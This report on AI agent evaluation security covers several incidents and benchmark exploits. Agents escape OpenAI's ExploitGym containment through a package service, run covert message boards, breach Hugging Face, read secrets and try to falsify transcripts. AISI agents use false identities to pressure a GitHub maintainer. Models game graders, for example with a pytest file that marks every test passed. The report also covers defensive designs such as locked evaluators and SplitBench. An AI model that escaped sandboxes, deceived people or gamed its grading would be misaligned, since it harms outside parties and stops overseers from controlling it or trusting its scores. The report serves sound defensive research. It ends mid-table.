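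After the July incident, OpenAI measured how much difference the missing safeguards would have made. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of the earlier level. A second model, which reviews risky tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI was testing its own products and knew what to look for, so these results may overstate how well the safeguards work.

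Still, they suggest that the testers removed more than the test required. A classifier that refuses all hacking must be removed, but an instruction to stay within the test environment, or a monitor for traffic leaving it, can remain without blocking the intended task.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether an agent can exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI's technical report, published in late August 2026, gives a timeline. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. The agents ran in isolated containers without direct internet access and installed packages through an internal mirror running JFrog's Artifactory.

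Many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart could exchange files without exploiting any flaw. In May, during training runs, agents that lacked a file they needed started leaving notes in Artifactory. One note, from May 12, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, which created a message board.

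By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, the permitted package service, to make it contact outside sites for them. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around that time, but the activity continued into June.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a second flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. Monitoring had worked, but the on-call staff mishandled the alert by advising that the run did not need to stop.

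The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4. Responders then found the unauthorized account and plug-ins. They took the service offline, rebuilt it without the shared credential and blocked the flaws they had identified. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the message board existed or how significant it was. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

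Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service just after midnight UTC on July 8. They also set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names, which required only permission to install packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this board and more than 70,000 messages and files. They point out that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, so removing the shared credential could not restore isolation between agents.

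The containers also failed on July 9, when two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then went through Artifactory, the package service, which the controls allowed. The block on outbound access therefore depended on the security of that service.

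On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters.

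Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud stores.

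On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the incident. OpenAI disclosed it on July 21, thirteen days after its agents returned to the internet. In that first notice, OpenAI (2026) still described the test environment as "highly isolated".

The incident also nearly corrupted the evidence from other tests. On July 9, agents replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, to run their own code on the target they were supposed to break into. OpenAI found no sign that any test had used the false image. Agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, with limited success.

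### Causes and repairs

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. The agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. Both accounts of the attack suggest that the agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI says they aimed to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

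Earlier leaks during training probably made the behaviour more likely. The research model had trained while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. When OpenAI reviewed training records, it found that agents had sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings, and that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs. A developer that closes a hole in a training sandbox may therefore still have a model that has learned to look for similar ones.

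In an emergency response on July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, moved all workloads of this type into microVMs, initially with no outbound access, and began removing Artifactory from the environment. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

In its permanent design, OpenAI assumes that agents will break some of the controls. It was still building parts of this design when it published its report. High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. It is also adding tripwires to detect intruders and using its own models to search for weaknesses.

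Two layers help only if they can fail separately. Suppose two controls each have a 1% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, both controls fail in one test in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If both rely on the same package service, a flaw in that service can defeat both, and the chance of both failing stays near one in 100. Even the one-in-10,000 estimate is too low when thousands of agents are searching for flaws and sharing what they find.

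OpenAI has also expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but staff had received a useful alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A new default for severe alerts may therefore be the more important fix. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

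Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's plan therefore includes training that discourages agents from gaining unauthorized access and from exploiting graders and tools.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI found that its own agents had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

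No agent escaped the sandbox of virtual machines that isolated it from AISI's other systems. But AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and the agents used this access to carry out the harmful actions. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, broke through controls on outbound access.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour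 against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The separation between runs also failed. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The ten runs are therefore not independent. About a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, but this figure is not an estimate of how often the model would act this way in isolation.

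AISI attributes the misbehaviour partly to a faulty prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet. It cannot yet tell how far they believed they were still inside a fictional test.

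The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. AISI's security team noticed them when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. However, it had relied on general security monitoring, and an agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitors that can block actions during a run and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

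### Permitted destinations and permitted actions

AISI is also building finer network controls into its ranges. The simplest is an allowlist, which names the sites a sandbox may contact. It limits where requests can go but not what they do there. OpenAI let agents contact Artifactory, and they used it to store messages and fetch outside pages, and also attacked the service itself. GitHub lets people download code, but also open accounts, post comments and propose changes to other people's software.

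METR acknowledges the same problem in its documentation. An agent allowed to download packages from a public registry may also be able to upload data to it. Hawk can therefore send traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that examines each request. For most sites on the allowlist, the proxy accepts only request types meant for reading. On GitHub, an agent can copy a repository but cannot send changes back. Testers can also allow only particular parts of a site. The proxy can add a password to approved requests, so the agent never has the password.

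Even a request to read a page can carry information out of the sandbox, because the agent chooses the web address and can put a message in the path or the search terms. OpenAI found agents doing something similar during training, hiding notes to one another in addresses that a shared page stored. Some sites also change data in response to a request that should only read it. A proxy that checks only the type of request would miss both the hidden messages and these changes.

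Giving an agent access to the whole internet often removes these protections. In most of Hawk's configurations, a tester who permits every site also loses the proxy, including its log and its rules about request types, so the runs with the widest access may have the least network oversight.

METR separates the network boundary, which limits where an agent can go, from the action boundary, which limits what it does. A person can enforce the action boundary by approving or rejecting each tool call before it runs. One person might manage this for a single agent, but not for 1,200 agents working around the clock, so large tests need an automated reviewer, which can also make mistakes.

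### Isolation and realistic tests

Without an internet connection, AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone outside unless they had first broken out of the sandbox. But a closed sandbox may make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because the agent cannot look up documentation or download new tools as a real attacker can.

Isolation can also make a task impossible. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. After a long search for a solution, it tried to get online by attacking Artifactory. Testers who tighten a sandbox should therefore check that every task can still be solved inside it, or the restriction may lead agents to attempt the escapes it was meant to prevent.

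An artificial environment may also reveal that the agent is being tested. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. They initially blocked all outside access except a connection to language models. The agent identified AISI from network settings and certificates and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also reconstructed part of the institute's research history from a list of more than a thousand model names. When the researchers hid some of this information, the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover it.

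OpenClaw also concluded that it was being evaluated. An agent that knows this may change its behaviour, which may produce a false pass. Removing every identifying detail may not help, since an empty environment can also suggest a test. However, the researchers had asked OpenClaw to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can discover, not how often agents look without being asked.

A test with internet access can still be unrealistic in other ways. In its assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. This makes them easier targets than well-defended real systems, so a high score may overstate the danger. AISI plans to build ranges with active defences, which would make tests more realistic without putting anyone outside the test at risk.

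Most tests of hacking ability are better run on a closed network with realistic targets, simulated defenders and local copies of the necessary tools. Building one takes time, and the copies will not include everything an attacker could find online. Some tests need live websites, for instance to see how an agent responds to hostile web content. For those, testers can restrict what the agent may do on each site and use a monitor that can stop the run. At AISI, the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action.

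## How a tested agent can change or read its own grading

An agent can get a false score without leaving its sandbox, because testers often grade its work there. A grader can compare a short text answer with the right one without running any code. But the same bug can be fixed in different ways, so the tester has to run a repaired program to see whether it works. This means the grader executes code that the evaluated system wrote.

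Like a malicious package in the harness, the agent's code has all the permissions of the account that runs it. Depending on those permissions, the agent may be able to copy the expected answers, change the tests or write its own grade into the results file that the harness reads.

### The flaw in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, one of the most widely cited tests of coding agents, takes its tasks from real bug reports on GitHub. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the bug, and submits a patch (a set of changes to the files). The harness applies the patch in a container, runs the project's tests there and reads the results from a log. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, which introduces the auditing agent BenchJack, describes how two design choices together create a serious flaw.

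Before grading, the harness restores the original test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But it leaves in place any new files the agent created. Pytest, the program that runs many of the tests, automatically loads a certain kind of settings file if it finds one in the project, and code in that file can change how pytest reports results. An agent can include such a file in its patch.

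The grader also accepts the outcomes reported from inside the container. It looks for tests marked as passed and cannot independently check them. BenchJack used a nine-line settings file to mark every test as passed and got full marks on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench, without fixing any bugs.

The underlying problem is that the harness trusts the log as its own record, although the agent's code helped produce it. Deleting every new file before grading would be a poor repair, because a legitimate fix may need new files.

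### Eight kinds of flaw

Other benchmarks have similar problems. The BenchJack researchers reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes.

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | In Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the agent has full control of the container where the harness later runs the tests. |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. |
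| Agent code running in the evaluator | In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader executes some answers as program code instead of reading them as text. |
| Instructions smuggled to a judge model | WebArena, a test of web browsing, inserts the agent's answer into the judge model's prompt without marking where the answer starts and ends. |
| Weak text matching | Some WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the right number, so a list of all the numbers from 0 to 999 passes. |
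| Gaps in the scoring logic | FieldWorkArena, a test of workplace tasks, checks that the agent sent the last message but ignores its content. |
| Trust in untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming projects, takes the score from a file that the agent can write in advance. |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives its database container access to the host's Docker controls, which the task does not need. |

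Some of these flaws are serious only in combination. Access to the Docker controls, for example, would not raise an agent's score if the agent had no way to use it. But AgentBench's grader also executes the agent's answers as code, so an agent could go from changing its score to controlling the host machine.

The researchers also turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The questions cover, for example, whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container, whether the grader validates an answer's format before processing it, and whether crashed tasks still count in the total. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that submits only empty answers. Any task on which it scores above zero has a gap in its scoring logic. This check would not expose the flaw in SWE-bench, where an empty patch correctly fails the tests, so the checklist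 also includes deliberately trying to break the whole evaluation.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Working through 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark is slow, so BenchJack automates the process. It directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in the published audit) through three stages.

In the first stage, reconnaissance, BenchJack reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions, lists the tasks and maps every point where data the agent controls reaches the evaluator. In the second stage, it scans for each of the eight flaw classes and records where each flaw is, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Conventional code scanners help with simple patterns, such as a command that executes text as code, but are less useful for errors in logic. In the third stage, BenchJack writes an exploit designed to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks,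 then runs and improves it.

To stay close to a real evaluation, the exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, use an ordinary agent and leave the benchmark's files alone until the run begins. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack still has a large advantage over most models under test because it has studied the evaluator's source code beforehand.

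BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each. On nine of them, the exploits scored between about 90% (on SkillsBench, a test of coding skills) and 100% (on several others) without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how insecure the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect one task each. Isolation failures were relatively few, but they often exposed a whole benchmark.

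An audit's result also depends on the auditor's skill and persistence. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit by the same group, in which the exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. In the later audit, BenchJack exploited all 369 OSWorld tasks. Although a working exploit proves that a benchmark has a flaw, a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it is secure.

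### Which repairs held

The researchers also tested whether a second coding agent could repair the flaws. They gave it each exploit, had it patch the benchmark, and then ran BenchJack again on the patched version. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Exploitable tasks before repair | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
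| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | Mixed agent tasks | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 99% | 99% |
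| FrontierSWE | Long software projects | 100% | 100% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected patches containing settings files that pytest loads automatically. BenchJack then put its code in an ordinary part of the program, which the tests also load. Banning certain files by name cannot solve this problem, because the agent has to be able to change the program it is asked to fix.

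The Terminal-Bench fix put random markers around the test output so that the harness would ignore anything the agent had printed elsewhere. But the agent still had full control of the container, so it could replace the program that runs the tests and make false results appear between the genuine markers.

On MLE-bench, the patch removed the private answers from the agent's container. But the test questions kept their identifiers from a public dataset, and the agent had internet access, so it could still look up most of the answers.

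The best predictor of whether a repair held was the source of the grader's data. Repairs tended to last when that data came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. This separation only partly protected SWE-bench Pro. Its repaired version cut off the network, made the agent's workspace read-only and interpreted the test logs on the host. BenchJack could no longer exploit any of the 465 non-Python tasks, but it still exploited 171 of the 266 Python tasks, where code from the agent's patch could influence the logs.

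The researchers then put the four benchmarks with the best results through a total of three rounds of repair. The share of tasks that BenchJack found exploitable fell to zero in WebArena and OSWorld, and below 10% in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. WebArena and OSWorld may still have exploits that BenchJack missed.

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were not part of this longer experiment, so it does not show how much their figures would have fallen with further patching. The study argues that benchmarks like Terminal-Bench need to be redesigned so that the tests run in a fresh container and the agent's files are read-only. This is a more convincing fix than another round of patches, since an agent that controls the machine doing the grading can usually work around a change to the grading code.

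### Cheating without instructions

BenchJack measures what an auditor can force a benchmark to do. It was told to look for exploits, whereas an ordinary agent is told to solve the task. According to the BenchJack study, the results do not show frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and models might find some of them hard to construct.

An attacker with less information also finds fewer exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks and found that frontier models given only the task description could hack 323 of them, or 16%. BenchJack's near-perfect scores came from a different set of tasks, so comparing the two results does not cleanly measure the advantage of seeing the source code. Both figures also describe which exploits are possible, not how often agents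 use them.

Researchers have to examine ordinary runs to learn how often agents cheat. CAISI searched its old transcripts with a language-model tool that flagged possible cheating, and people checked every successful case. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides the findings into two categories. Solution contamination occurs when an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. Grader gaming occurs when an agent exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. Contamination usually calls for removing the information or blocking access to it, and grader gaming usually calls for a better grader.

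Most of the contamination cases involved the internet, which CAISI had let agents access so that they could install packages. On the capture-the-flag test Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions and submitted the flags in three runs, and OpenAI's o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the bug fix. CAISI had also accidentally left a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where agents found it.

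Grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified was also rare. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. In one, it disabled the failing check. CAISI found contamination in 0.1% of the benchmark's logs and grader gaming in 0.2%, and both rates are lower bounds.

The much higher rate on its internal test of software vulnerabilities came from a set of only 15 tasks. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the rate probably reflects the design of those tasks as much as the models' tendency to cheat.

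Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files, and o4-mini did so most often, in eight cases. These edits had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading, although this does not stop BenchJack.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports higher rates on some tests, though its figures are now mainly of historical interest because they concern models from the first half of 2025. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST software tasks. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. The BenchJack paper cites METR for a rate above 30% across evaluation runs, but this fits only RE-Bench (43 ×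 0.7% ≈ 30%).

METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function there, although the tasks were also harder and the agent software was different. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a faster program for a graphics chip. Instead, its code searched the running evaluation's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

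The model seemed to understand the task. When METR showed o3 this plan and asked whether it followed the user's intention, o3 said no in ten out of ten trials. On another task, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. The people who took METR's tests for comparison had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

These counts were probably too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cheating that the other caught. METR compared the methods, reading only unusually high-scoring runs and using a monitoring model, on one set of runs from an older model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating. The monitoring model also found two others, and reading the high-scoring runs found one other.

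Newer models still cheat, according to results from 2026. METR (2026) reports that on tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating. In July, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

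These rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's. AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task, including failed attempts, while CAISI's percentages include only successful cheating. METR's 16% excludes failed runs, which makes it higher than the rate across all runs.

Some agents have also gained access to the grader itself. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing computer systems, an agent ran code in the container that did the grading. The designers now distinguish between suspicious attempts, deliberate exploits, and exploits that earned the reward. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, also separates its audit of ordinary leaderboard runs from trials in which agents were told to attack the benchmark. It counts an exploit only if the agent's commands show an intent to exploit, because the amount of visible reasoning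 varies greatly between models.

### Exploitable benchmarks and published scores

BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks shows that someone could get a high score on them without doing the work. Showing that a particular model cheated takes separate evidence.

Poolside, an AI company, checked its own benchmark results for reward hacking. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating because agents could find solutions in the project's version history or online. The company removed the leaked history, then examined its runs with a judge model and by hand. It found no significant reward hacking. However, it was checking its own models, and it had built the judge to detect those two ways of finding solutions, so it may have missed other kinds of cheating.

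In other cases, cheating did inflate published scores. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the version history, according to the BenchJack paper. The corrected score was 76.2%. It fell by much less than a quarter, presumably because the model could solve many of those tasks without copying.

A repaired version of SWE-bench Pro led to a larger correction. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 percentage points after the researchers closed the leaks. Other changes to a benchmark could cause part of such a drop, but it is too large to ignore when comparing leading models.

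Terminal-Bench's organizers have confirmed reward hacking on its public leaderboard. In several runs, the agent ForgeCode downloaded the solution from the internet and added it to its own instructions. The organizers set those scores to zero. They now require a transcript for every successful run and use an automated judge to look for reward hacking. They treat reward hacking by agents separately from cheating by the people who submit them, which can get an entry removed.

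Flawed tests are a separate problem. Buntz mentions that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified after finding faults in the tests for 59.4% of the problems it audited. A faulty test can pass an honest agent's wrong solution, so this percentage does not measure how often agents cheat.

Even a low rate of cheating can matter if it affects the tasks that decide the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was 11.3 hours when detected cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) when the affected runs were left out. Few tasks were long enough to measure such a capable model, and the model had cheated on several of them.

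METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Estimates from the same runs differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on the scoring rule, which a leaderboard might not mention. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without transcripts and a statement of how the testers treated cheating.

A low rate of detected cheating can also be misleading. In its 2025 post, METR warned that developers who penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. METR suggested fixing the scoring function instead. This removes the opportunity to cheat without training the model to hide its cheating, but it works only for exploits that somebody has noticed.

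## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the program that calculates its score, it can choose the score. The simplest defence is to lock the evaluator, which means scoring every run with a clean copy of the evaluation code that the agent cannot change. This works well against edits to the evaluation code, but testers need stronger separation when the grader has to run the agent's code.

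### Locking the evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how effective locking is. They gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each run started in a fresh folder containing the training script, the evaluation script and the data. The agent could propose changes to any file. The harness applied the changes, ran both scripts, recorded which data files the training script opened, and compared the reported score with a reference score.

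About half of the agents' runs included an attempt to tamper with the evaluation, although nobody had told the agents to cheat. These attempts produced false scores without locking, but locking prevented all of them from affecting the score. The median run took 25–31% longer, mainly because these agents triggered repeated evaluations and each one needed extra trusted calculations. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2% to the run time.

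The tampering rate is weak evidence about current agents. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and are now old, and any edit to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both models had the same 50% rate across an even mix of two agent designs, so the rate may depend more on the designs than on the models. The benefit of locking is more likely to apply to current agents, because a clean copy of the script gives the same result whatever the agent's reason for editing the original.

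Locking the evaluator does not stop data leakage, in which the agent trains its model on the test answers. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that tried both tampering and leakage. With only the evaluator locked, leakage succeeded in every run, because the clean script correctly scored a model that had already seen the answers. When the researchers blocked access to the test data but left the evaluator unlocked, leakage stopped but tampering always succeeded. With both defences in place, neither attack succeeded in any of 240 runs.

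The unscripted agents made no recorded attempt to read the test data. However, the logging covered only the main process and could miss files opened by programs it started.

### A separate environment for the tests

In a coding task, even a clean set of tests has to run the agent's program. Many benchmarks therefore run the tests in a separate verifier, a fresh environment that receives the agent's files. If the agent replaced a system tool or left a program running in its own container, neither carries over to the verifier.

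In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automatically built separate verifiers for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. For each task, they ran the official solution, noted which files it changed, and set the verifier to accept only files from those locations. They then improved the verifiers in repeated rounds of attack and repair. A repair had to pass a review, accept known good solutions, and leave the task solvable for an agent that had not seen it before.

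GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, carried out the attacks and repairs. Stronger models then attacked the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 got full marks by cheating.

| What the attacker knew | Original benchmark | Separate verifier | After repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
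| The task and the verifier's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest success rates stayed within about two percentage points of their original level, so the repairs did not work simply by making the tasks harder. The published exploits became less useful once the grader was separated from the agent, presumably because many relied on access the agent had lost.

Separation alone barely slowed an attacker who could read the verifier's code. In one task, the agent had to fix a calculation in an astronomy package, and the verifier received the agent's whole project folder. The agent could replace the real test files by including its own. After the first repair, the verifier accepted only the file that contained the calculation. But the code in that file still runs in the same environment as the tests, where the verifier decides the result.

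Even a separate grader can pass a stolen answer, but it can catch invented results. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the grader runs outside the sandbox and recalculates the expected results on hidden data. This exposed an agent based on DeepSeek-R1-Zero that had submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. The checks visible to the agent only confirmed that the file existed and that the figures had the right format.

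In another run, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records. It found a folder of the grader's working data and copied the answer from there, using two commands instead of about eight. The answer was correct, so the external grader accepted it. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task as intended. Simple hardening of this kind reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success did not decline.

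### How SplitBench separates running from judging

A separate verifier is still vulnerable because the agent's code runs next to the program that judges it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) introduces SplitBench, a framework that runs the two in different places. Its example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent must extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that a program can take every second character of a piece of text. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` must then give "ace".

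In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expression, the expected answer and the comparison between them. The file runs in the same environment as the agent's modified code, which could read the expected answer, "ace", from the file or interfere with the comparison.

SplitBench shuts down the agent's environment once the agent has finished. It captures only the files the agent changed in the ABS source code, leaving out test files and old compiled programs.

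SplitBench next places the captured files in a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the new version of ABS there. This second environment has no network connection and contains no expected answers.

A trusted grader outside the environment holds the answers. It sends in a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`. A small program called an adapter runs each expression in the new version of ABS and returns the value without checking whether it is correct. If the agent has added the feature correctly, `"abcdef"[::2]` returns "ace". SplitBench checks that the reply has the permitted format and size, and the trusted grader then compares each value with its stored answer.

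This design assumes that the agent's code will take over the test environment. The code can replace the adapter and send back any reply, but a message that all the tests passed is useless because the grader compares values. The code receives the list of expressions only at this point, and it cannot get outside help. If the tests are good, producing the right values usually requires implementing the requested feature.

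SplitBench also gives each group of tests its own copy of the environment and deletes that copy afterwards. This blocks an exploit in one Terminal-Bench task, where the agent must write a file that works as both a Python program and a C program. In the original test, the Python part runs first and can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs the two parts in separate copies, so the replacement never reaches the C test.

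If the code crashes, takes too long or sends a malformed reply, the grader records a failure, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking the adapter. SplitBench does not run the agent's code for tasks where the grader only needs to read a file, such as a list of chess moves.

### Converting existing benchmarks

A secure design is of limited use if every benchmark has to be rebuilt from scratch. Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one AI agent rewrote the grading and another reviewed the result for mistakes. The median cost was about $10 per task at public prices. The reviewers sent back 173 of the 180 conversions at least once and found security problems in 67 of them, so an unreviewed first attempt would often have been unsafe.

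Fourteen of the 22 failures came from limits of the design. Some tasks require a running server or special system privileges. Others set a speed target, which SplitBench cannot verify because the agent's code controls the environment that would measure the time. The other eight had practical causes, such as tasks that were too large.

To see whether the conversions changed the results, the researchers had two ordinary coding agents attempt the tasks, then graded the same files with both the original graders and SplitBench. They agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed the test files or added broken ones, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

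The 98.7% figure leaves out some cases, including seven submissions that SplitBench rejected outright because two conversions could not handle a certain type of file link. Agreement between the graders also does not show that either is right, since both will pass the same bad solution if the original tests are too weak to catch it.

Each conversion also had to withstand attacks written for that task. The original graders accepted 230 of the 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. The 230 is more informative, because SplitBench includes only conversions that rejected every attack prepared for them, which guaranteed its zero. The zero shows that the conversions fixed these particular weaknesses, but an attacker who adapts to the new design would be a harder test.

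### Adaptive attacks on SplitBench

For that test, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing grade on each converted task without solving it. In one set of attempts, the model had a description of SplitBench's design. In the other, it could also read all of the task's grading code, but not the expected answers.

| Outcome | Design known | Design and grading code known |
|---|---|---|
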